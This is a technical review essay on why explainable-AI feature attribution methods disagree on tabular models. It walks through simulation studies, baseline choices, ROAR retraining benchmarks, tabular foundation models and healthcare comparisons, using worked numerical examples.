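For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their work. Twenty-two said that they almost always run several attribution methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the results disagree, by which they meant different top features, a different order or opposite signs. In a second study, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

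Krishna and colleagues also measured the disagreement on two tables: COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, which has twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. With a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs among six methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but neither of the first two agreed with either of the last two.

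A simple explanation for the split is that the first pair of methods measures slopes and the second measures contributions. Krishna and colleagues suspected that methods disagree more on complex models because the true explanation is harder to recover. That may be part of the reason, but the same split appeared with logistic regression, where anyone can read the coefficients directly.

Nobody can tell from real tables which scores are right, because the true effects are unknown. Niklas Koenen and Marvin Wright therefore simulated tables with known effects for *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*.

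### One formula and four groups of methods

Their demonstration uses the formula

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + ε

X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed with variance 1, the first around 0 and the second around 2. X₃ is uniform between −1 and 2, X₄ is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, and ε is random noise. Koenen and Wright trained a ReLU network on 2,000 such rows, computed attributions for 1,000 more, and sorted the methods into four groups:

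- Sensitivity methods, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, report slopes.
- Fixed-reference methods report contributions from a reference that the user doesn't choose. For gradient × input it is zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. In a ReLU network, its simplest version gives the same scores as gradient × input.
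- Reference-based methods leave the baseline to the user. They include integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity at the baseline.
- Shapley-based methods average over many baselines drawn from the data. Expected gradients does this with integrated gradients, and DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT.

The differences are easiest to see on the formula itself, without noise or a network. Take a row with the values −1.5, 2, 1 and 1:

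| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | −1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | −1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from the column means | −1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The gradient for X₁ is 1 in every row because an extra unit of X₁ always adds one unit to Y. The contribution of X₁ is −1.5 in this row but would be 1.5 in a row where X₁ was 1.5. The trained network's gradients were much like the formula's. They were close to 1 for all three linear features and spread almost evenly for X₃, as expected when the slope is 2·X₃ and X₃ is uniform.

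X₂ makes the largest contribution when the baseline is zero and none when the baseline is the mean, because in this row it equals its mean. X₃ scores 0.75 against the mean row but 0 as a Shapley value, since the square of its mean is 0.25 while the mean of its square is 1. Gradient × input's score of 2 for X₃ is the only number in the table that poorly measures what it is meant to measure. It is twice X₃'s contribution from zero because the method uses the slope at X₃ = 1 for the whole range from 0 to 1.

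### Correlation with the true effects

For the main simulations, Koenen and Wright used tables with 12 independent features whose effects simply add up:

Y = β₀ + β₁·g(X₁) + … + β₁₂·g(X₁₂) + ε

The function g was a straight line, a line with bends or a function with jumps. In other tables, all 12 features were categorical, with 4 or 12 levels and evenly spaced effects from −1 to 1. They repeated each setting 200 times with new data and a new network. For each feature, they then computed the correlation between its true effect βⱼ·g(xⱼ) and its attributions across 1,000 test rows.

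Differences in baseline don't affect this measure. In an additive formula, changing the baseline adds the same constant to a feature's contribution in every row, which doesn't change the correlation. If a network had learned the formula perfectly, integrated gradients would score 1 with any baseline.

The plain gradient, however, can't do well when the effect is linear, because the correct slope is the same in every row and a constant can't correlate with anything. The computed slopes vary only because of small irregularities in the network, and there is no reason to expect these to follow the feature's effect. The gradient's correlations varied widely around zero, and Koenen and Wright compare its performance to guessing. They are right that slopes can't be used as contributions, but the low correlations don't show that the slopes were wrong.

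With standardised columns and the usual encodings, most contribution methods agreed with one another and correlated strongly with the true effects. One version of LRP, which weights positive and negative scores differently, did badly. Gradient × input did well on linear effects but much less well on effects with bends or jumps, because the slope at the input is a poor guide to how the output changes between zero and that input.

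The correlations also depend on how well each network learned its table, because the true effects come from the formula that generated the data. With linear effects, the networks explained 92 per cent of the variance in new rows, as much as a linear regression did. They explained about 75 per cent with effects that had bends, at most 60 per cent with effects that had jumps, and 37 to 60 per cent with categorical features. Some of the gap between attributions and true effects therefore comes from the networks' errors. All the methods were applied to the same networks, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the size of any one correlation.

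### Scaling and encoding

Koenen and Wright compared leaving continuous columns unscaled, standardising them, and dividing each by its largest absolute value. The networks predicted about equally well in all three cases. But without standardising, the zero-baseline methods became less accurate and less stable, especially when the effects were not linear. The column means ranged from −2 to 2, so in an unscaled column zero could lie two standard deviations from a typical value. Dividing by the largest absolute value doesn't move the mean to zero either. Using the column means as the baseline restored the accuracy and stability of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, but this isn't possible for gradient × input because its reference is fixed.

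Koenen and Wright compared four encodings for categorical features. Label encoding numbers the categories, which imposes an order that they may not have. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, and dummy encoding drops one of those columns, since the rest determine it. Binary encoding writes the category's number in binary, with a column for each digit. A feature with 12 categories therefore takes up 1, 12, 11 or 4 columns, respectively. Koenen and Wright added up the scores of each feature's columns. The encoding also changes the meaning of a zero baseline, which stands for the dropped category in dummy encoding but for no category in one-hot encoding.

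Label encoding hurt the zero-baseline methods, much as unscaled columns did. Koenen and Wright recommend one-hot encoding categories and standardising continuous columns. The plain gradient sometimes correlated negatively with the true effects of categories. They suspect this happened because training never constrained the network's slope between the values 0 and 1.

Changing how a feature is represented can change its attribution even when the model stays the same. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to a boosted-tree model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. For one person, age had a score of 0.99 and ranked first. They then grouped ages into 12 equal bands, replaced each age with the median of its band, and explained the same classifier's prediction for the same person.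 Age's score fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth. In other tests, putting White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into a single category brought the importance of race close to zero. Hwang and colleagues warn that a lender could use such ordinary data preparation to hide its model's reliance on age or race.

### Weak and strong effects

For another set of 200 networks, Koenen and Wright gave four features a coefficient of 0.1, four a coefficient of 0.4 and four a coefficient of 1. They expected even a good method to do worse on the weak effects, because noise makes those harder for the network to learn.

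The reference-based and Shapley-based methods identified the effects in every setting, and their accuracy improved as the effects grew. The Shapley-based methods were slightly better on weak and medium effects. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP did especially well on binary and categorical features with the reveal-cancel rule, which treats positive and negative influences on a unit separately. Ordinary SHAP, which uses only the network's outputs, gave similar results. Gradient × input again had trouble with nonlinear effects, including strong ones, so its errors there can't all come from a weak signal.

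For binary features, the plain gradient had a strong negative correlation with the true effects. Gradient × input had the same problem when the binary effects were weak.

### The gradient's advantage at finding relevant features

The gradient did far better at a different task. Koenen and Wright generated tables with 20 features, where only the ten even-numbered ones affected the outcome. For each test row, they selected the ten features with the largest absolute attributions and computed the F1 score. Because ten features are relevant and each method selects ten, this score equals the share of selected features that are relevant, and choosing at random would give about 0.5. They averaged the scores over 1,000 rows and 500 repetitions, and varied the amount of training data.

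The plain gradient separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly for linear effects and for categories, even when the network had little training data. SmoothGrad matched it except on categories, where its noise probably blurred the gradients too much. Both also did well on nonlinear effects, though the Shapley-based methods did better with large training sets. Gradient × input was generally worse.

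A relevant linear feature has about the same slope in every row, and an irrelevant one has a slope near zero. The constant slope ruined the gradient's correlations, but here it helps the gradient rank relevant features above irrelevant ones. A contribution, by contrast, is near zero whenever a feature is close to its baseline. If ten relevant features are independent and normally distributed, more than half of all rows have at least one of them within a tenth of a standard deviation of its mean. In such a row, a method that uses the mean as its baseline scores that feature near zero, and an irrelevant feature may take its place in the top ten.

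This explains why integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, with the column means as baseline, did much worse at selecting features than at matching their effects. It doesn't explain why the Shapley-based methods did better, since for a linear model they also give a feature at its mean a score of zero. Koenen and Wright suggest that a single baseline may shift the scores and distort the rankings, or that averaging over many baselines may bring the scores of irrelevant features closer to zero. The second explanation seems more likely for linear effects, because both kinds of method should then have the same baseline shift.

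### How much of the disagreement comes from baselines

Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. They base this on the finding that scores from most contribution methods rise and fall together from row to row, and the methods disagree only on how features rank within a row. Shifting a feature's scores by a constant produces this pattern. In the demonstration row, integrated gradients ranks X₂ first when the baseline is zero and last when it is the column means, although X₂'s two sets of scores would correlate perfectly across all rows.

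The claim can't extend to the plain gradient, which has no baseline, and Krishna and colleagues found the sharpest split between gradients and contributions. It is convincing for contribution methods on the tables that Koenen and Wright simulated, but they acknowledge that those tables had no interactions or correlated features.

Interactions between features make the effect of a baseline less predictable. In the loan model with three applicants, income's contribution from a zero baseline was 6 for A and 10 for C. With the average applicant as the baseline, it was 2 for A and 0 for C, which reversed their order. Changing the baseline can't reverse the order in an additive model, because it shifts income's contribution by the same amount in every row.

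Methods can also disagree when they share a baseline, as integrated gradients and Shapley values did for min(x₁, x₂). Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, compared integrated gradients with Shapley values computed from a single reference row. They proved that the two are identical for any smooth additive model and for plain products such as x₁·x₂·x₃. For the slightly more complicated function

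f = x₁·x₂²

they differ. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), so that the output rises from 0 to 1. The Shapley rule again gives each feature one half. Along the straight path that integrated gradients follow, both features equal α. The slope for x₁ is then α², which averages one third, and the slope for x₂ is 2α², which averages two thirds.

Feng and colleagues also fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 simulated rows, once with an additive formula and once with several kinds of interaction, and compared the two methods at 100 random points. The fitted network introduced small differences between the methods even where the true formula implied none. Feng and colleagues judged the differences to be modest and recommend using whichever method is more convenient, which favours the Shapley version because it also works for decision trees. Their predictors were independent, however, so the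 result is reassuring only about interactions.

Wright later returned to both of the missing conditions as a co-author of *GRANITE*. There, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement to two sources: how a measure counts interactions, and how it fills in features that it treats as unknown. Their example is

f = 3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄

where X₂ and X₃ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, X₁ has mean zero, and X₄ tends to be higher when X₃ is 1. Consider a row with X₁ = X₂ = 1. If we learn only X₁, the expected output doesn't change, because X₂ could have either sign, so X₁ scores 0. If we learn X₁ last, the output changes by 3. The Shapley value splits the interaction and gives X₁ 1.5. All three scores use the same reference data, so the baseline has nothing to do with the difference.

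X₄ has no interactions, but it is correlated with X₃. In a row where X₄ = 1, its own term adds 2. A measure that ignores X₄ when filling in X₃ gives X₄ a score of 2, while one that uses the correlation gives it about 2.76, because X₃ is more likely to be 1 when X₄ is high. This second kind of disagreement is closer to what Koenen and Wright had in mind, since it concerns what to compare a feature with. Choosing a different baseline row wouldn't remove it, though.

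Herbinger and colleagues tested their account on hourly bike rentals. They split the data into regions chosen to reduce interactions, then compared two measures of a feature's effect, one that includes its interactions and one that leaves them out. After one split, 26 to 30 per cent of the original disagreement remained, depending on the model, and after three levels of splitting only 3 or 4 per cent did. Interactions evidently caused nearly all of the disagreement between those two measures. But the measures differed only in how they handled interactions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the disagreement between methods such as LIME and DeepLIFT has the same cause.

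An interaction can also make a single method's score misleading. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses the function x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂ at the point (1, −0.7). If the features are independent with mean zero, x₁ contributes 1 on its own and −0.7 through its half of the interaction, so its Shapley value is 0.3. This value is small because two large effects nearly cancel, but a reader would take it to mean that x₁ is unimportant in this row.

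Correlated features complicate simulations further, because a feature's true effect in the data may differ from its effect in the model. Suppose x₁ causes x₂ and the model uses only x₂. Integrated gradients give x₁ zero, which is correct for the model, yet changing x₁ in the world would change x₂ and hence the prediction. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) simulated tables with known causal links like this and ranked the features by the effect of intervening on them. For features at the start of a causal chain, the rankings from standard integrated gradients differed considerably from the true ones. A version that follows the causal links matched the true rankings almost perfectly, but the user must supply the links, and Michiels and colleagues say it isn't meant for debugging a model. In Koenen and Wright's tables the features were independent, so a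 feature's effect in the data would match its effect in a network that had learned the formula.

Even with the same method and baseline, two equally accurate models can have different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proves that if the true relationship contains an interaction, attributions for different types of models will still differ, however much data the models train on. Sarpong and Commey, who consider only methods, list five choices that define an attribution: the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of perturbed copies, and the rule for passing scores back through a network.

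### A benchmark that the gradient wins

A newer benchmark ranks the methods on tables almost the other way round. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, wanted the correct answer to describe the model and not the data, and they wanted to avoid off-distribution rows. They used three features, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of one hundredth, and labelled a row positive if

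0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

They trained a network on these labels, which it reproduced with an F1 score of 0.98. The true importance of a feature, by their definition, is the change in the network's output when that feature drops by one step:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x with xⱼ one step lower)

Every altered row is still on the grid, so the network has been trained on rows like it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues then scored each method by its overlap with these values, where 1 is a perfect match:

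| Method | Overlap with the true values |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.98 |
| LORE (a rule-based method) | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.56 |

They conclude that no method is best for every kind of data. For tables, though, which method scored best depended largely on how they defined the true effects. The change over one small step is very nearly the slope, which the gradient measures, times the step size. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME all used zero as their reference, which can be a hundred steps from the input.

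Sensitivity and contribution can differ widely under the labelling formula. At x₁ = 1 the first sine curve is at its peak, so lowering x₁ by one step reduces the sum by only about 0.00006, while lowering it to zero reduces the sum by 0.5. At x₂ = 0.5, the same changes to x₂ reduce the sum by about 0.003 and 0.18. By the benchmark's definition, x₂ therefore matters far more than x₁, even though x₁ contributes nearly three times as much when measured from zero.

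Koenen and Wright had already objected to an earlier benchmark by Guidotti, one of the framework's three authors, arguing that gradients are not a suitable standard for methods that divide up an output. Contributions are likewise not a suitable standard for methods that measure sensitivity, and this objection applies to Koenen and Wright's own correlations and to the synthetic tables in *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which define the truth as a form of contribution.

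The gradient's 0.98 suggests that this network is smoother than the image classifier Smilkov and colleagues studied, whose derivatives could vary widely between photographs that look identical. If this network had been as irregular, its slope at a point would have poorly predicted the change in output over even one grid step.

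## Per-row accuracy and global rankings on test tables, income data and credit data

A method can score individual rows accurately but still rank a table's columns badly when its scores are averaged across rows. In *AGOP-IxG*, Raj Kiran Gupta Katakam of Credit Karma tested row scores on simulated tables and column rankings on two real tables. The five methods tested were SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, gradient × input and Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG. AGOP-IxG did best on the simulated rows, but came last on one real table and third on the other, where all five methods were close. Katakam concludes that AGOP-IxG suits explanations of individual decisions, and that the choice of method matters little for a global ranking.

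### Filtering one row's gradient through all the others

AGOP stands for average gradient outer product, a matrix that summarises a model's slopes over its training data. The method works in five steps:

1. For each of the n training rows, compute the gradient gₖ of the score for the class that the network predicts.
2. Multiply every pair of entries in each gradient, and average the products over the rows: M = (1/n) · Σₖ gₖgₖᵀ. The entry of M for two columns is large if both tend to have steep slopes in the same rows.
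3. Split M into its principal directions (eigenvectors), drop those with no more than 1 per cent of the strength of the strongest, and rebuild the matrix from the rest. Call the result M_K.
4. Multiply the gradient g of the row in question by M_K, and then multiply each entry by the row's distance from the column mean: aⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) · (g·M_K)ⱼ.
5. Take absolute values and divide by their total, so that the scores become shares.

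Without the matrix, this would be gradient × input with the column means as the reference. Katakam reasons that strong directions reflect what the network consistently responds to, while weak ones are mostly noise.

The loan model with three applicants shows a drawback of the filter. Its gradients are (2, 0) for A and (5, −3) for both B and C, so the matrix M has 18 and 6 on its diagonal and −10 off it. Both directions pass the 1 per cent threshold. The filter turns A's gradient of (2, 0) into (36, −20), which gives debt a nonzero slope even though its slope for A is zero. This happens because multiplying by M replaces A's gradient with a weighted average of all three applicants' gradients, and those of B and C are steeper than A's.

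The three rows have a mean income of 2 and a mean debt of 1.83. With this mean as the baseline, AGOP-IxG gives 68 per cent of A's attribution to income and 32 per cent to debt. Integrated gradients with the same baseline gives debt no attribution, because debt has no effect on the score anywhere between the mean and A. SHAP also uses other rows, but only as comparisons for the applicant's values. AGOP-IxG uses the other applicants' slopes too, so A's explanation can change when different people apply, even if the model stays the same.

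### Three simulated tasks

Each simulated table had 5,000 rows, 20 standardised columns and three classes. The generator computed a score for each class, added random noise, and labelled the row with the highest-scoring class. In the linear task, the scores were weighted sums of the first five columns. In the "sparse" task they were

s₀ = sin(x₀) + x₁²

s₁ = x₂·x₃ + x₄

s₂ = cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃²

and in the interaction task they were x₀·x₁ + x₂, x₃·x₄ + x₅ and x₀·x₃ + x₁·x₄. The other columns, 15 in the first two tasks and 14 in the third, were pure noise.

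Katakam defined a column's true attribution by multiplying the slope of the generator's score for the class by the row's distance from the mean, then converting the product to a share. For example, a row of the second class in the sparse task might have x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0.5 and x₄ = 2. The slopes are 0.5, 1 and 1, so the products are 0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the true shares are 17, 17 and 67 per cent.

For each task, Katakam trained a network on 80 per cent of the rows and explained the test rows that the network classified correctly. The table shows the average rank correlation with the true attributions, and then the share of attribution that went to noise columns. Each figure is an average over four repetitions with new data and a new network.

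| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71; 7% | 0.52; 24% | 0.53; 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64; 16% | 0.51; 41% | 0.47; 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56; 25% | 0.40; 45% | 0.43; 53% |
| Gradient × input | 0.52; 30% | 0.40; 46% | 0.43; 54% |
| LIME | 0.70; 17% | 0.36; 62% | 0.23; 63% |

A method that gave every column the same score would assign 75 per cent of its total score to noise columns in the first two tasks and 70 per cent in the third. AGOP-IxG had the lowest noise share throughout. It took at most a tenth of a second per table, compared with 33 seconds for SHAP. LIME fits a linear model and, as expected, did well only on the linear task.

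The correlations understate how well the methods ranked the columns. The noise columns all have a true importance of zero, so a method that gives them slightly different scores gets a lower correlation even if it ranks them all below the real ones. Under the standard formula for tied ranks, such a method can reach at most about 0.76 on the linear task and between 0.52 and 0.62 on the sparse task, where each class's formula contains two or three columns. AGOP-IxG and SHAP were therefore fairly close to the maximum on the sparse task.

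The benchmark's definition of truth also puts SHAP at a disadvantage on the nonlinear tasks. In the example row, the product x₂·x₃ adds only 0.5 to the score, but the slope-based attribution assigns 0.5 to each of its two columns. Exact Shapley values for the generator's formula would split the product equally between the two columns, giving shares of 10, 10 and 80 per cent, and would score lower on the benchmark because these shares differ from the slope-based ones.

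### The generator and the network

These true attributions describe the formula that generated the data, while the methods explain a network trained on the data. The scores for gradient × input show how far the network was from that formula. Gradient × input is calculated in the same way as the true attributions, except that it uses the network's slopes. It put 30 to 54 per cent of its attribution on noise, and would have put none there if the network's class scores had matched the generator's.

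Much of that may accurately describe the network. Katakam's networks had more than 110,000 weights and only 4,000 training rows. On the nonlinear tasks they classified every training row correctly but only about 84 or 85 per cent of test rows. Katakam attributes the gap to random noise in the labels, and takes the perfect training accuracy as evidence that the networks could not have done better. That accuracy is stronger evidence of memorisation, because the noise changed some training labels too. Even the generator's own formula gets those rows wrong, so a network that gets them right has fitted the noise. Meaningless columns make this easier because they help to tell rows apart.

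Katakam accepts part of this argument and leaves misclassified rows out of the comparison, because high scores on noise columns in those rows "may correctly reflect what the model used". But a network that memorised some training rows by their noise columns also has slopes for those columns at other rows, including test rows it classifies correctly. Shuffling the noise columns and counting how many predictions change would show how much the network relies on them.

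Training on class labels constrains only the differences between class scores, because adding the same function of the inputs to all three scores changes no prediction. That function could depend on any column, and its gradient would be added to the gradient of each class score.

In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) distinguish explanations that are "true to the model" from those that are "true to the data". AGOP-IxG's results are good evidence that it recovers which columns matter in the data. But if the networks did use noise columns, the low attribution shares it gives them would misdescribe the networks. An analyst looking for memorisation would want to see those columns in the explanation.

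Katakam attributes the low noise shares to dropping weak directions, which is plausible for the linear task, where the filter kept 2 of 20 directions. On the interaction task, the filter kept 19 directions and dropped almost nothing, yet the noise share still fell from 54 to 40 per cent. That improvement must come mainly from the weighting, which pulls each row's gradient towards the steepest slopes in the training data.

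### ROAR: remove the top columns and retrain

Real tables have no known generator to compare with, so Katakam used ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) designed it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to fix the main fault of deletion tests, which is that the output may change only because the altered input is off-distribution. They replaced the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy means a better ranking.

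A network classified 77 per cent of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent after Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels. A network retrained on such images reached 64 per cent, so most of the original drop came from the first network's unfamiliarity with the altered images, not from lost information.

Hooker and colleagues also checked the procedure on a simulated table with 16 columns, 4 of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the informative columns last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while they were removing uninformative columns, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until they began removing the informative columns.

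Like leave-one-covariate-out importance, ROAR has trouble with redundant features, because the new model can use whichever ones remain.

Katakam adapted the procedure to tables by averaging each column's share of attribution over the training rows, which gives one ranking per method. Katakam then replaced the top 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 per cent of columns with their means in every row, retraining the network each time. The ROAR score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of columns removed, so lower is better. The curve runs from 0 to 0.5, so the average accuracy is twice the score.

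The Adult Income table has 45,222 people and 104 columns after one-hot encoding, and the task is to predict whether someone has a high income. The Credit Card Default table has 30,000 clients and 23 columns.

| Method | Adult Income | Credit Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient × input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
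| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

The methods' average accuracy ranges from 78.8 to 80.1 per cent on the income data and from 74.9 to 76.7 per cent on the credit data. Katakam concludes that all five "identify comparably important features". They may, but similar scores could also mean that the test doesn't distinguish good rankings from bad ones. A random ranking would help to decide, but Katakam didn't include one. Hooker and colleagues did, and found that on photographs the plain gradient and integrated gradients were no better than a random ranking.

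### Why removal had little to reveal

On the credit data, the original network was right for 77.4 per cent of test clients. In OpenML's *dataset_default_of_credit_card_clients* (2024), a public copy of the table, 23,364 of the 30,000 clients did not default, so always predicting "no default" would be right 77.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the network.

The data do contain useful information. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, split the same table into training and test sets of the same sizes and trained a random forest that was right for 82.1 per cent of 2,000 test clients, only about four points above the constant prediction. The forest was better at ranking clients by risk, with an AUC of 0.79. In a ROAR test, AUC would have had much more room to fall than accuracy.

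The low starting point undermines the scores. If a ranking were so good that its first removals destroyed all the information in the table, and the retrained networks then always predicted "no default", its ROAR score would be about 0.389, worse than all five methods Katakam tested. Those methods scored lower only because their retrained networks did worse than a constant prediction. The cause is probably overfitting. It can't be lost information, since a network can make the constant prediction however many columns are missing. The small differences between methods may partly measure how much each set of remaining columns encouraged overfitting.

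On the income data, by contrast, accuracy rose from 81.5 per cent to about 82 per cent for every method except LIME after Katakam removed the top 5 or 10 per cent of columns. Katakam suggests that the retrained network switched to correlated columns. That could explain why accuracy didn't fall, but the rise suggests that the original network was overfitting and that removing columns helped. One-hot encoding also makes some columns redundant, since a retrained network can infer "married" from the other marital-status columns if only that one is missing.

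Even a clear ROAR result might provide little information about the original model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give an example with two columns, each a random 0 or 1, where the outcome always equals the first. Suppose a method marks the first column as important for some models and the second for others. Replacing its answers with a fixed ranking that always puts the first column on top improves the ROAR score, because removing that column always destroys the only useful information, even though the fixed ranking contains no information about any model. Song and colleagues found a similar effect on photographs, where blurring the attributions without using the network improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

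Both of Katakam's tests therefore reward finding the columns that matter in the data, whether or not the network uses them. The tests differ in both task and data, since one scores individual rows of simulated tables and the other scores global rankings on real tables. Koenen and Wright saw the order of methods change between tasks on simulated tables alone, but in Katakam's results the change of data could be responsible. Running ROAR on the simulated tables would separate the effect of the task from that of the data. The results so far give little reason to think that AGOP-IxG is better for rows than for rankings.

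### The models that now run on tables

Katakam tested only ordinary feed-forward networks, which many analysts of tabular data don't use. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) write in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* that boosted trees remain the standard choice for accurate credit scoring, often with a separate explanation method added afterwards. SHAP is a popular method for this.

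The strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN. Developers train these large networks in advance, mostly on millions of synthetic tables. An analyst then supplies a labelled table and new rows, and the network predicts their labels without further training. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 tables of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 and a similar model, TabICLv2, had the best average results, with the largest gains on small tables and where defaults were rare.

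In September 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* reported first place on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables. On a more varied benchmark, tuned ensembles of ordinary networks still did better on large tables and on data from later periods or new groups, such as a hospital absent from the training set. All three kinds of model will therefore probably need explaining for some time.

Gradients are poorly suited to TabPFN-3.5, the newest of these models, which receives each value's rank within its column as well as the value itself. A tiny change in a value rarely changes its rank, so a plain gradient would miss most of what the model learns from ranks. Recent studies mostly use Shapley values instead. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) applied SHAP to TabPFN on a simulated table with two informative columns and reports negligible scores for the random columns. In Katakam's networks,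 SHAP put 16 to 50 per cent of the attribution on noise. The tables differ, but the contrast fits the suspicion that those networks actually used their noise columns.

Astronomers have used the same approach for quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies. *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026) explained TabPFN 2.5's predictions for 100 objects and compared the feature ranking with one from a tree model. Both rankings had the same two infrared measurements and one ultraviolet measurement in their top six. This suggests that the two models found similar patterns, but it doesn't test whether either explanation is faithful.

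Shapley values are slow to compute for such models, because each one requires many predictions. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built ShapPFN, a small foundation model that outputs a contribution for every column and adds them up to make its prediction, so completeness holds by design. During training, they also penalised contributions that failed to match the model's average output when some columns took values from other rows. On 14 tables, the contributions explained 96 per cent of the variance in those from Kernel SHAP, and took 0.06 seconds to compute instead of 610. Without the penalty, they explained only 18 per cent, even though they still summed exactly to the prediction.

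Foundation models can also help explain other models. The conditional version of SHAP requires the expected output given each possible set of known columns. With 8 columns that means 254 regressions, which is impractical if each one requires training a network. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) used TabPFN for the regressions because it needs no retraining. In most of the paper's comparisons, TabPFN gave the most accurate values, especially for smooth models. For models with jumps, it was slightly less accurate than tree-based estimates but much faster.

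Fonseca and Stoyanovich's ExplainerPFN estimates Shapley values without access to the model, using only a table, the model's predictions for it, and patterns learned from synthetic tables. It performed about as well as methods given 2 to 10 real SHAP explanations to learn from. But two models can make identical predictions on a table and have different Shapley values, and Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that their method can't tell such models apart. So an auditor could not rely on it to show that a lender's model ignores race, though an applicant could use it to learn what probably drove a refusal.

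### Explanation metrics on four healthcare tables

In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) compared explanation methods on four healthcare tables, covering Caesarean births, diabetic eye disease, breast cancer and early signs of diabetes. They applied SHAP and LIME to the same random forest for each table, so differences between their explanations can't come from the model.

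Qureshi and colleagues measure fidelity by how closely an explanation reproduces the forest's predicted probability. SHAP scored 1.000 on every table, and LIME scored between 0.79 and 0.89. As they point out, SHAP's score is guaranteed, because the attributions from its tree version always sum to the model's output. LIME's score is more informative, because its linear model doesn't have to match the forest. On the eye-disease table, LIME's model agreed with the forest's classification for only 54 per cent of patients, so its coefficients there describe a rule that often classifies patients differently from the forest.

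The two methods also ranked features differently. The average correlation between their rankings of the top features was 0.66 for early diabetes and 0.46 for Caesarean births, but only 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.08 for eye disease.

Another measure was how much an explanation changed when a little random noise was added to each patient's values. SHAP's explanations changed less than LIME's on all four tables. But the noise was added without regard to what the columns meant, so it could turn a yes-or-no answer coded as 1 into 1.01. Qureshi and colleagues caution that the results don't show how explanations would respond to realistic differences between patients.

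Feature scores can also be stable but worthless. The study included TabNet, a neural network that produces its own feature scores. On the breast cancer table, these scores hardly changed when the inputs did, making TabNet the most stable method there, but it classified only 43 per cent of the tumours correctly.

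## Averaging attributions into one ranking: income, health and genotype data

Analysts who have attributions for every row of a table usually want a single ranking of the columns as well. The common shortcut takes the absolute value of every score and averages down each column:

Iⱼ = (1/n) · Σₖ |aⱼ(xₖ)|

Here n is the number of rows and aⱼ(xₖ) is the score of feature j in row k. The SHAP software package ranks features this way, and Katakam's column rankings for the ROAR test used a version of it. Averaging makes sense only if a column means the same thing in every row, which is true of tables but not of texts.

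We average absolute values because positive and negative scores cancel. With the average applicant as the baseline, the integrated gradients for the three loan applicants were 2, −3.5 and 0 for income, and 0, −1.5 and −1.5 for debt. The signed averages are −0.5 and −1, so debt appears to matter more. The absolute averages are 1.83 and 1, which puts income first. In a linear model with independent features, each column's signed SHAP scores average to zero over the background data, however large its coefficient.

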